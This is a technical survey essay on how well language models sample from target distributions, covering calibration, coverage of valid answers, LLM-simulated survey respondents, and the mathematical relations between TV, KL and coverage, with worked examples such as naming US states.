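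For facts of this kind, calibration conflicts with validity. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. That is often preferable, since someone who wants to know where a person had lunch isn't helped by plausible made-up answers, even if they appear at the right frequency. The conflict doesn't arise for a question like "Name a US state", because every valid answer appears many times in the training data.

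### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

For simple targets, the prompt can state the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to learn them. Models still fail to give answers at the stated rates, even though they can often write out the correct distribution in the same situation. This gap is less surprising given that writing out a distribution and sampling from it are different tasks.

To write out a target of 70% A and 30% B, a model only has to make the text containing those two numbers likely. To sample from the target in independent draws, it has to give "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3 at the point where it answers. Training can reward the correct written target, but there is no correct output to reward when the model samples, because A and B are both acceptable and only their probabilities can be wrong.

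Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o this target in 200 separate calls at temperature 1, and every reply was A. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, GPT-4o gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the two percentages changed the repeated answer from A to B, so the model did use the numbers in the prompt. When the target was 50% each for the first and last of five options, all 200 replies were the first option, so the model correctly avoided the middle three but also never gave the last.

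On a set of five such targets, the mean TV of the sampled answers was 0.52. Seven other ways of prompting for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning and examples in the prompt, helped little, with mean TVs between 0.43 and 0.52. When GPT-4o described the target in one reply, either as probabilities or as a list of example draws, the mean TV was 0.03.

Raising the temperature does not fix this. For a 70/30 target, the log-probabilities of the two answers should differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On some targets, Jang and colleagues measured a difference of more than 14 between GPT-4o's top two tokens. Temperature divides this difference, so reducing it from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of 14/0.85 ≈ 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

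A model can also fail at calibration by giving an unlikely answer too often. *Sample What You Say* reports a test in which the prompt specified a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, gave heads a probability of 0.678. Always answering tails would have matched the target almost exactly. On 27 targets with at most twelve possible outcomes, the model's median TV was 0.37. The researchers calculated this figure from the model's probabilities, not from a sample of its answers, so sampling error can't explain it. Before further training, four larger models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better on a separate set of targets, although such training narrows the gap.

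The small model also gave correct statements for 90% to 100% of the targets in five of the six families of distributions, but this is limited evidence that it knows how likely each outcome is. For example, one prompt describes repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551 and asks for the name of the distribution and its parameter. The model only has to recognize a geometric distribution and copy the number. When it had to list outcomes with their probabilities for less familiar distributions, its lists had a median TV of 0.71 from the target. For this model, at least part of the problem may be that it can't work out the probabilities.

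The tests with GPT-4o have a milder version of the same weakness. Their prompts contain the target probabilities, so GPT-4o can describe the distribution mostly by repeating them. The results clearly show that GPT-4o doesn't act on numbers it can read and repeat, but they provide little evidence about what other information the model has.

### Where the sampling goes wrong

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models understand the distributions they fail to sample from. For each target distribution, they made 1,024 independent calls to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini families. The targets included a uniform digit from 0 to 9 and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every sample failed the statistical tests, with p-values close to zero, including those from the larger models.

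The results changed when Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt. In one example, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by 7, got about 4.5, rounded down to 4 and chose the colour at position 4, counting from zero, which was purple. With a fresh random number for each call, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the test for the normal distribution. These models can turn a random number into a draw from the target distribution, but they lack a source of random numbers. When they had to make up the number themselves, they favoured certain values and the bias returned.

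Giving a model a code tool doesn't automatically fix this. The Gemini models wrote sensible code for random draws, but the results repeated, apparently because the environment that ran the code started from the same internal state each time. When told to start the random number generator from something that changes, such as the current time, Gemini 3 Pro sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line of code that does this.

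The failure also affects tasks that require unpredictability. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows how often the patrol inspects each server will choose the one it inspects least. Against a uniform patrol, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls.

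Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in all eleven models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used fifteen standard distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten models failed the statistical test on all fifteen, and the other passed only on a binary target of 70/30. With a sample of 1,000, such a test can reject a model for a fairly small error, but many of these errors were large. On the 70/30 target, seven of the eleven models were off by about 0.3, the same error as a model that always gives the more likely outcome.

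When the models gave all 1,000 values in a single reply, the median model passed one of the fifteen distributions and the best passed six. These values are not independent draws, so the model could compensate for earlier ones. The experiment measured only sampling, so it doesn't show whether the models could have described the same distributions.

Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three tuned models with their base versions, which were trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions. Mean TV on five targets was between 0.19 and 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. In the OLMo 2 family, mean TV rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. There are exceptions, such as a 70/30 target on which the tuned Llama 3.1 model did better than its base version, with a TV of 0.02 against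 0.15.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that models assign to each digit when asked for a random one. The total variation distance (TV) from uniform was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.12 for its base version. A base model's error is much smaller, but it is still not a reliable sampler.

### Targets that the prompt doesn't give

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They can't put the target in the prompt because it is what they want to find out. Instead, they usually describe an imaginary person to the model, collect that person's answer, repeat this for many people and count the answers. This method assumes that each answer is a random draw from what such people would say.

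Jang and colleagues tested the assumption on 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with answers on a five-point scale. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party followed the proportions in a Pew survey. The average TV between its answers and the real results was 0.46. With only 100 answers, even a perfect sampler would have a TV of about 0.08 by chance if the five options were equally popular. When GPT-4o instead estimated the whole population's answers in a single call, the TV was 0.22.

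The main reason for the difference seems to be that each imaginary person is too predictable. When Jang and colleagues asked the same imaginary person the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations they tried. Real people who share those six characteristics often disagree. The direct estimate was still better when the imaginary people had the characteristics of the actual respondents to each question, so an unrepresentative set of people doesn't explain the difference.

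This test is harder than repeating a 70/30 target because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The error of 0.22, compared with 0.03 on the targets that GPT-4o could copy, also shows the limits of what the model knows. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found similar errors when models wrote out the distribution of opinions or book preferences in particular demographic groups. GPT-4 had an average TV of 0.204 and Claude 3 Opus 0.219, compared with 0.250 for human annotators who guessed the same distributions.

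Meister and colleagues point out that beating the annotators is not much of an achievement, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposite political party. Using a random-number generator to draw answers from GPT-4's written distributions would remove the sampling problem, but the answers would still be 0.204 away from those of the real groups on average.

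## Distribution matching: the whole output follows the target

Distribution matching requires that Q(z) = P(z) for every z to which the target assigns a probability, where P is the target distribution and Q is the model's. Here z could be a bare answer, a complete text with its exact wording, one person's answers to a whole questionnaire or a series of moves in a game. In practice, Q only has to be close to P, as measured by a distance such as TV.

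Distribution matching is the same as calibration when there is one prompt, the draws are independent, each answer is its own group and the target concerns only answers. The target is then a list of answers with their probabilities, and a model that gives each answer at its listed rate matches it fully.

Many papers call this reduced case "distributional alignment". *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), for example, defines the goal as a small distance between the distributions of the model's answers and people's answers, for each question separately. The benchmark by Meister and colleagues also compares distributions one question at a time. Such tests don't measure how the model words its answers, whether they change correctly with the context, which answers go together, or whether one draw depends on another.

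### Wording and content within an answer

Suppose the target for the state question is bare names in 80% of replies and full sentences in the other 20%. A model that always writes full sentences has a TV of at least 0.8 from this target, even if it names each state exactly 2% of the time.

With longer texts, the unspecified part can be most of the output. Reif and colleagues show a set of replies to a request for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Most of the figures were called Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence template. Suppose we group such biographies by profession, and botanists, engineers and aviators all appear at their target rates. The model would be calibrated under that grouping, but most of the figures could still be called Elara. Models also favour the full name "Elara Voss", which, according to Reif and colleagues, did not appear in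 public records or published text before 2023. A target based on older human writing would therefore give it almost no probability.

Grouping by both profession and name would catch this, but the number of groups multiplies with each feature we add. Fifty professions, a thousand names and twenty sentence templates make a million combinations, too many to check by counting.

### Context and subgroup

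A target can also depend on who is asking or whom the model is supposed to speak for. A model can get the overall rates right and the rates within each group wrong, like the forecaster who gives everybody a 50% chance. If the target differs between groups, the model has to reproduce both the differences between them and the disagreement within each one.

Some models reproduce the differences between groups fairly well. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models complete a 68-item questionnaire about work, each answering as 100 real Lithuanian employees whose profiles were in the prompts. They then changed one fact in a profile and had the model answer again. Changing a manager to a non-manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. However, this effect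 ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across models. Changing the level of education moved the answers by an average of 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 among the employees, although only 15 of them had just a secondary education. Changing gender had very little effect on average (0.06), and the employees showed no clear gender difference either.

Models do much worse with American politics, where they exaggerate the differences between the parties. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. They used Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B on three surveys and GPT-6.1-Sol on one. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real gap. Simulated members of the same party also disagreed too little. The standard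 deviation within a party was 83% to 91% of the human value for Qwen, 56% to 63% for Gemma and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, both ratios were between 0.98 and 1.09.

A model's answers can also vary too much. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like particular groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. OpinionGPT's answer rates were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups. But its answers often varied more than those of the real group, while the prompted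 model's varied far too little.

### Which answers go together

Suppose a survey asks two yes/no questions. In the target population, half the people answer yes to both and half answer no to both. The model answers each question independently, with a 50% chance of yes.

| Answers | Target | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 0.25 |
| No, yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| No, no | 0.50 | 0.25 |

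Each question on its own has a TV of 0, but the TV over pairs of answers is ½ × (4 × 0.25) = 0.5. This error matters when someone uses both answers together. For example, a campaign that wants to know how many people support both proposals would get 25% from the model, when the true figure is 50%. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give a more extreme example, in which the model always gives opposite answers to the two questions. It still gets the rate for each question right, but the TV over pairs is 1.

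The same failure occurs in real models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on answers to single questions from an international survey of teachers and tested it on teachers from countries not in the training data. The average JS divergence from the real answers was only 0.012 for single questions but 0.150 for whole combinations of answers to related questions. Their own method, which also learns how answers go together, reduced the divergence for combinations to 0.013 and kept it at 0.012 for single questions.

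They also compared Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions. It is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. The model trained on single questions differed from the human value by 0.772 on average, so its simulated teachers must have answered almost as if each question had gone to a different person. The other method's error was 0.003.

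One possible remedy is to show the model its earlier answers before it gives the next one. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models this way, with the questions in a fixed order, each simulated person's answers became much more consistent, but the rates for single questions became less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Their method therefore uses two models, one for the rates and one for the combinations, and then reweights complete questionnaires to correct the rates while largely preserving the link between answers. For example, suppose the second model produces "yes, yes" 60% of the time, "no, no" 20% and each mixed pair 10%. Its rate of yes is then 70% for each question, but the first model's estimate is 50%. We multiply the weight of each questionnaire by about 0.58 for every yes it contains, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Both rates are now 50%, and the two answers agree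 in 78% of questionnaires, compared with 80% before.

The order of the questions can also matter. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a problem known from missing-data statistics, where separate rules for filling in each answer from the others may not fit any single joint distribution. Suppose a model says yes half the time to whichever of two questions comes first. Its two answers agree 90% of the time if question A comes first, but only 60% of the time if question B does. Both orders give the correct 50% yes rate for each question, but the TV between their distributions of answer pairs is 0.3. Huang and colleagues use a new random order for each simulated questionnaire, which averages over the orders.

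Models that answer from a profile, without fine-tuning on survey data, tend to have the opposite problem, which is that their answers to different questions correlate too strongly. Bang and colleagues looked at pairs of questions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. The correlations between the models' answers were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people.

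Qwen and Gemma answered every question separately and couldn't see their other answers, so the link between answers comes from the profile. If being a Republican largely determines a simulated person's views on both climate and veterans, the two views will be correlated across the population. Correcting the overall rates for each question doesn't remove this link. On one survey, the correlations were still 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level after the correction. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratio, 4.6, but it gave all of a person's answers in one reply, so the format may explain part of it.

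The work questionnaire gave a similar result. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on several properties, including the rates of individual answers and the correlations between questions. For reference, they scored a simple program that draws each answer independently at the human rate for that question. This program scored 0.997 on the rates and 0.011 on the correlations. The best language model scores were 0.90 on the rates and 0.81 on the correlations, so the models clearly reproduce some of the relationships between answers.

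A purely statistical method did about as well as the best language model, though. A Gaussian copula reproduces the rates and pairwise correlations in a dataset without using the meaning of the questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted one to the answers of the 163 employees whom the language models did not simulate. Its overall score was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the real answers of the 100 simulated employees. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the copula was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire and they had only profiles.

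Another of their tests doesn't depend on any weighting of the scores. They trained a classifier to tell simulated employees from real ones and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random simulated person as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across the 37 language models, the median AUC was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97, but the classifier couldn't tell copula-generated people from real ones. One difference is that a simulated person's answers varied less across the questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for a real person.

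The excess coherence can produce false findings. Organizational psychologists often test chains of influence, such as whether attitudes to change affect engagement with work, which then affects performance. The simulated employees showed statistically significant effects along four of seven chains for which the real data showed none.

Williams and colleagues studied joint structure specifically, but their evidence on it is weaker. They computed the correlations between all pairs of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then measured how well the two patterns agreed. The agreement was 0.158 for the prompted model and 0.090 for OpinionGPT, which had been closer on the rates. Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999. But OpinionGPT was slightly better at matching the size of the correlations, so neither method is clearly better overall. The correlations also use only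 the average answers of ten groups, so they show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but reveal little about individuals. The comparison shows only that both methods are very far from the human pattern.

### Dependence between draws

A rock-paper-scissors player wants to choose each move with probability 1/3, independently of earlier moves. Suppose the player instead picks the first move at random and then cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. Each move still has probability 1/3 in every round, so the frequencies match the target. Coverage is also complete, since any three consecutive rounds contain all three moves. A player who chose independently would play all three moves in three rounds only 22% of the time (6 of the 27 possible sequences).

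But the cycling player is easy to beat. An opponent who knows the pattern can predict every move after the first. Over three rounds, independent play gives each of the 27 sequences probability 1/27, while the cycling player produces only three sequences, with probability 1/3 each. The TV is therefore

3 × (1/3 − 1/27) = 8/9.

With one round it is 0, with two it is 2/3, and with n rounds it is 1 − 3/3ⁿ. As the number of rounds grows, it approaches 1, the value at which the two players' distributions over whole games would not overlap at all.

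As with the model that names the states in alphabetical order, a count can't detect this. *String Seed of Thought* scores models by counting their answers over separate calls, which is reasonable for independent draws. But a model can remember the earlier rounds of a game, so the paper also has models play rock-paper-scissors against bots that look for patterns. Correct frequencies alone wouldn't be enough to pass this test.

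The target sometimes requires answers to be correlated. If researchers interview the same people twice, for example, most give the same answer both times. Imagine two simulators of a question on which the population splits 50/50. In the first, every simulated person flips a fair coin at each interview, so half of them change their answers. In the second, half the people always say yes and the other half always say no, so nobody changes. Both simulators produce the right rate of yes answers at each interview, but the share of real people who change their answers is somewhere between the two.

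Bang and colleagues checked this against a survey whose respondents answered the same questions again ten days later. The real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. People simulated with Qwen did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on how the researchers described them and adjusted their answers. Someone who used these simulated people to study changes in opinion would see about twice as much change as there really was.

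This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's imaginary people were too predictable. Both complaints can be right, partly because the models differ, but more basically because a profile such as "a 45-year-old white man, a strong Republican" can stand for one person or for everyone it fits. If it stands for everyone, repeated answers should vary as much as those people disagree, whereas one person's answers should mostly stay the same. Independent draws from a short profile can't do both. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the ordinary Qwen profiles until they were about as consistent as real people, the members of each party converged on the same set of answers, and the correlations between questions became less accurate.

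To address this, the researchers add lasting differences between simulated people with similar profiles. Each person receives a level of interest in politics, personal values and, for those less interested in politics, specific issues on which they disagree with their party. The researchers then make each person's answers more consistent and adjust the overall rates to match published results for each party. With Qwen, simulated people now switched sides in 7.4% of cases. With consistency at 90% of the human level, the error in the correlations was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies did not have the same effect, so longer profiles don't explain the gain.

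Bang and colleagues also show that checking only one part of a joint distribution can be misleading. Raising the temperature for the ordinary Qwen profiles reduced the error in the correlations from 1.65 to 1.48, but it did so by making the answers more random, which weakens every correlation, including those that were already right. The consistency of the simulated people fell from 52% to 34% of the human level.

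### New questions and new groups

A model that matches the answers to questions it was trained on might only have memorized them. Jo tested this in the reduced case, where only the rates for each question matter. He fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on most of a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and tested it on the rest. He measured the mismatch with Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far along the answer scale. The average distance was 0.22 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the new ones, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

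Much of the gain also carried over to other topics. Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or COVID-19, and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination improved, with the largest gains between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions. General habits, such as not putting nearly all the probability on one option, may explain some of this. A single temperature for all questions already reduced the distance to 0.17.

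Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers in a survey of 100 people. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the questions lowered the average TV on new ones by only 0.07, to 0.67. For about 20% of the new questions, none of the model's answers matched any in the survey, even after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning also changed behaviour unrelated to the target. The model trained on *Family Feud* cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. The model trained on Pew questions still wrote normally but got worse at multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. These results all come from one very small model, so larger ones may well do better.

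Jo tested new questions and topics but not new groups of people. Huang and colleagues tested both, and also tested combinations of answers. On a European survey of personal values, the JS divergence between their method's combinations and the real ones was 0.009 for new countries, 0.021 for new sets of questions and 0.045 when both were new. On the teacher survey, it was 0.013 for new countries, 0.043 for new questions and 0.029 for both. New countries seem to be easier than new questions, but the tests used different questions, and some of those may have been harder to predict.

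### Is there a target for open-ended text?

Distribution matching is harder to define for open-ended text than for a survey. A survey has a fixed list of options, and researchers can count how many people choose each one, but nobody can write down the probability of every possible short story about a lighthouse. Reif and colleagues write that natural language has "no agreed-upon units of variation". We could count plots, names, sentence structures or moods, and each count would give a different distribution, so there is no single obvious target to match.

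We can use a target distribution without writing it down, because a sample from it is enough to make comparisons. If a thousand people write lighthouse stories, their stories can stand in for the target, and we can compare the model's stories with theirs on any feature we like. Language models are also trained on samples, since nobody has ever written down the distribution of human text.

Distribution matching is hard to measure because most prompts have only one human reply. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, pool many prompts to get around this. They took 20,000 short passages from a model's training data and split each into an opening of three to five tokens and a continuation of two to four. The model then wrote its own continuation for each opening. They measured the variety in the opening-continuation pairs and removed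 the part that comes from the openings alone. The result is roughly an effective number of different continuations.

For OLMo, whose training data is public, the number was 339 for the human continuations. For the model's continuations, it was 297 when the software sampled from the model's full distribution and 219 when it always picked the most likely token. Wu and Farnia found gaps in the same direction for the two other model families they tested, Pythia and GPT-Neo. So even with unrestricted sampling, these models' continuations seem to vary somewhat less than the text they learned from.

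However, this compares only spread, and a model could have the right spread with the wrong content. We also learn little about plots or characters from a few tokens of continuation. If we compare complete stories instead, every story in a sample of a thousand human ones will almost certainly be unique, so we can't estimate how probable any particular story is. We can estimate the rates of broad features, such as how often the lighthouse keeper dies, but finer combinations of features soon become too rare to count. We also can't use the sample to distinguish a good model from a program that copies human stories from it at random, because the program would match the sample perfectly without being able to write a new story.

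The target also depends on whose stories are sampled. A thousand stories each from a fan-fiction site, a school and a literary magazine would give three different targets, none of which is the distribution of human stories in general. Yang and colleagues had this problem with their fan fiction. Even a perfect match would only mean that the model writes as the sampled group did under those conditions, and whether that is desirable depends on the task.

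I think the objection succeeds against the idea of one complete target for open-ended text, but it doesn't rule out partial ones.

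## Which requirement implies which

We can prove how the three requirements relate when the target is simple enough to write down. A model that matches its target is calibrated under every grouping. A model calibrated on single answers eventually produces every valid answer if its draws are independent and the target gives each valid answer nonzero probability. Neither implication holds in reverse, and even a perfect match doesn't guarantee coverage in a sample of a given size.

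### From matching to calibration to coverage

The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. If Q(z) = P(z) for every output z, then Q(G) = P(G) for every group G, because the model's sum and the target's sum have the same terms. For the same reason, calibration on a fine grouping implies calibration on a coarser one. If every state has the right probability, so does every region. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because different sets of numbers can have the same sum.

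For coverage, take a finite valid set V and let p be the smallest target probability of any answer in it. If the model is calibrated on single answers and its draws are independent, a particular answer is missing after n draws with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one answer is missing can't exceed the sum of these chances:

P(some answer is missing) ≤ |V| (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is above zero, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. Taking ln(|V|/δ)/p draws is enough to keep the chance of a missing answer below δ. For fifty states at 2% each and δ = 5%, that is 345 draws, close to the 341 from the coupon collector's problem.

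The proof fails if the target leaves out a valid answer. Suppose the target comes from the replies of a hundred people, none of whom said Wyoming. A perfectly calibrated model then never outputs Wyoming.

The implication also fails when replies aren't independent. A model could pick a state at random for its first reply and then repeat that state forever. Before the first reply, each reply has a 2% chance of being Ohio, so the model is calibrated, but a sample of any size contains only one state.

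Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, have to exclude a similar case. They study algorithms that are given random examples from an unknown set and must then sample almost uniformly from the whole set. Suppose the set contains a million valid programs, and an algorithm is given a thousand of them and returns one of the thousand at random. Averaged over all possible training sets, every program comes up equally often, so the TV is 0. But with any one training set, 999,000 programs never appear, so the TV is 0.999. They therefore measure TV with the training set held fixed.

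### Five samplers for the state question

Suppose the target is independent draws with a 2% chance of each state, and the wording doesn't matter. If we group the states into the four census regions, the targets are 18% for the Northeast (9 states), 24% for the Midwest (12), 32% for the South (16) and 26% for the West (13).

The table compares five samplers. The uniform sampler meets the target exactly. The alphabetical sampler starts at a random state and cycles through the states in alphabetical order. The California-heavy sampler returns California 87% of the time, the probability *SimpleStrat* reports for GPT-4, and for simplicity splits the remaining 13% evenly among the other states. The no-Wyoming sampler gives the other 49 states equal probability. The last sampler represents each region by a single state, so it returns New York 18% of the time, Illinois 24%, Texas 32% and California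 26%.

| Sampler | Distinct states in 100 draws (expected) | All 50 in 5,000 draws | TV over regions | TV over states | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 43 | Almost certain | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Alphabetical | 50 | Certain | 0 | 0 | No |
| California-heavy | 12 | Almost certain | 0.64 | 0.85 | Yes |
| No Wyoming | 43 | Impossible | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| One state per region | 4 | Impossible | 0 | 0.92 | Yes |

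The uniform sampler fully satisfies calibration and distribution matching, but on average it misses about 6.6 of the fifty states in a hundred draws. With a smaller sample, coverage and distribution matching become practically incompatible. The chance that fifty independent uniform draws are all different is 50!/50⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10²¹. A model that must name all fifty states in fifty replies has to avoid the states it has already named, so its draws aren't independent.

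The alphabetical sampler does this. It has full recall and the right frequencies, but it produces only 50 of the 2,500 possible pairs of consecutive replies. Its TV distance from the target over pairs is 0.98, for the same reason as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

The California-heavy and no-Wyoming samplers show how much coverage and closeness to the target can differ. Measured by TV, the no-Wyoming sampler is very close to the target and the California-heavy sampler is very far from it, but only the California-heavy sampler can eventually name every state. After 100 draws, the expected number of states named is 43 for the no-Wyoming sampler and 12 for the California-heavy one. The expected counts are equal, at 49, after about 1,465 draws, and from then on the California-heavy sampler has the higher expected recall.

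A sample of 100 answers would hardly distinguish the no-Wyoming sampler from the uniform one. Both produce about 43 different states, and the uniform sampler also omits Wyoming in 13% of such samples.

The last sampler has the same problem as the random-number model that only answers 4 and 7. It is calibrated by region but has the table's worst TV over states.

Measures of spread don't determine coverage either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as e^H/|V|, where H is the entropy of the valid answers in natural-log units and e^H is roughly the number of equally likely answers that would have the same spread. The no-Wyoming sampler scores 0.98. The California-heavy sampler scores 0.05, below the one-state-per-region sampler's 0.08, although it can produce twelve times as many states. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore define recall separately, as the share of valid outputs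 that a model can still produce after the software discards unlikely tokens.

Two of SimpleStrat's main results measure different things. Its prompting method reduced the KL divergence between Llama 3's answers and a uniform target by 0.36 on average, and it raised GPT-4o's recall over a hundred draws by 0.05. The paper uses recall for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't provide the full answer probabilities. That is a sensible choice, but the recall gain doesn't show whether GPT-4o's answers came closer to uniform.

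### When the match is only approximate

No real model matches a target perfectly, but a small error has bounded effects. If the total variation distance (TV) between the model and the target is at most ε, the probability the model gives each group is within ε of the target's. Validity is also at least 1 − ε, as long as the target gives invalid answers no probability.

Coverage is more fragile, because the model can drop an answer altogether once ε reaches p, the target probability of the rarest valid answer. If ε is smaller than p, every answer keeps a probability of at least p − ε and eventually appears. For example, a TV of 0.01 on the state question leaves every state with at least 1%, so about 690 draws are enough for a 95% chance of full coverage. The no-Wyoming sampler is exactly at the limit, since its TV and Wyoming's target probability are both 0.02.

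The limit becomes much stricter as the valid set grows. With 10,000 equally likely book titles, a model with a TV of 0.02 could leave out 200 of them. To guarantee that no title is missing, the TV would have to be below 0.0001, and nobody is likely to establish that from a sample. So for large valid sets, a good TV score is almost no help in judging whether every answer can appear.

If the TV distance is at most ε, the answers that the model never gives have a combined target probability of at most ε. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, a small TV distance from a uniform target corresponds to a low hallucination rate and approximate breadth, meaning that the sampler can produce most of the valid set.

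The converse holds for a sampler that gives equal probability to every answer it can produce. If a share h of its possible answers is invalid and it misses a share b of the valid set, its TV is the larger of h and b. The sampler's distribution and the target are both uniform, so their overlap is the number of answers they share divided by the size of the larger set, and TV is 1 minus the overlap. A sampler that names all fifty states and all ten Canadian provinces equally often has h = 1/6 and b = 0, so its TV is 1/6. The California-heavy sampler has h = b = 0 and a TV of 0.85, which is possible only because its probabilities are so unequal.

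### What happens to KL when an answer is missing

If a model never gives one of the valid answers, KL(target‖model) is infinite, but KL(model‖target) can be finite. The three faulty samplers with independent draws have the following divergences, in bits.

| Sampler | KL(target‖model) | KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| California-heavy | 2.75 | 4.36 |
| No Wyoming | Infinite | 0.03 |
| One state per region | Infinite | 3.67 |

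KL(target‖model) is infinite when the target includes an answer that the model never gives, so a finite value guarantees that every answer in the target eventually appears in independent draws from the model. A finite KL(model‖target) instead guarantees validity, meaning that the model gives only answers that the target includes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms, "mass-covering" for the first order and "mode-seeking" for the second.

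KL(model‖target) is 0.03 for the no-Wyoming sampler because its distribution is the target restricted to 98% of its probability. For any such restriction, this KL is minus the logarithm of the share that remains, and −log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.03 bits, or 0.02 with natural logarithms. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the corresponding result for a model that copies one component of a mixture and omits the others. It concludes that this order of KL "never penalizes the absence of uncovered modes".

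A model that always says California has a KL(model‖target) of −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, against the uniform target, which is a substantial penalty. The penalty is finite, though, and depends on how much probability the target gives the missing answers. If the target gave California 87%, the penalty would be only 0.2 bits.

A finite KL(target‖model) doesn't guarantee coverage in a practical number of draws. Suppose a sampler outputs Wyoming once in a million draws and is otherwise uniform. Its KL(target‖model) is only 0.26 bits, about a tenth of the California-heavy sampler's. But it takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of outputting every state, while the California-heavy sampler takes about 2,600.

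A small enough KL guarantees coverage. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), with KL in natural-log units. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this to bound the error in each output's probability. For the state question, a KL below 0.0008 keeps the TV below 0.02, so no state can be missing. *TMPO* presents the bound as an advantage of KL(target‖model), but Pinsker's inequality holds in either order. The order matters mainly when the divergence is too large for the inequality to help, which is probably usual for language models.

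Ordinary language-model training uses the mass-covering order. It minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log Q(y) over the training texts y. This average equals KL(data‖model) plus a constant that depends only on the data. The model has to keep some probability on everything in the training texts, but the amount can be tiny. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* argues that this is why raising the temperature often fails to improve recall, and that it works well only if training has already pushed the model towards coverage. The paper proposes training losses that target precision and recall directly.

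Discarding unlikely tokens removes the guarantee. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the losses compound over a long output if the model's ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens. For example, a filter that excludes a tenth of the remaining valid continuations at each of twenty positions leaves 0.9²⁰, about 12%, of the valid outputs reachable.

### The coverage profile

KL combines slight and severe shortages into one average. *The Coverage Principle* separates them with a measure called the coverage profile. For a single prompt, the definition is

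Cov_N = probability, for an answer y drawn from the target, that P(y)/Q(y) ≥ N

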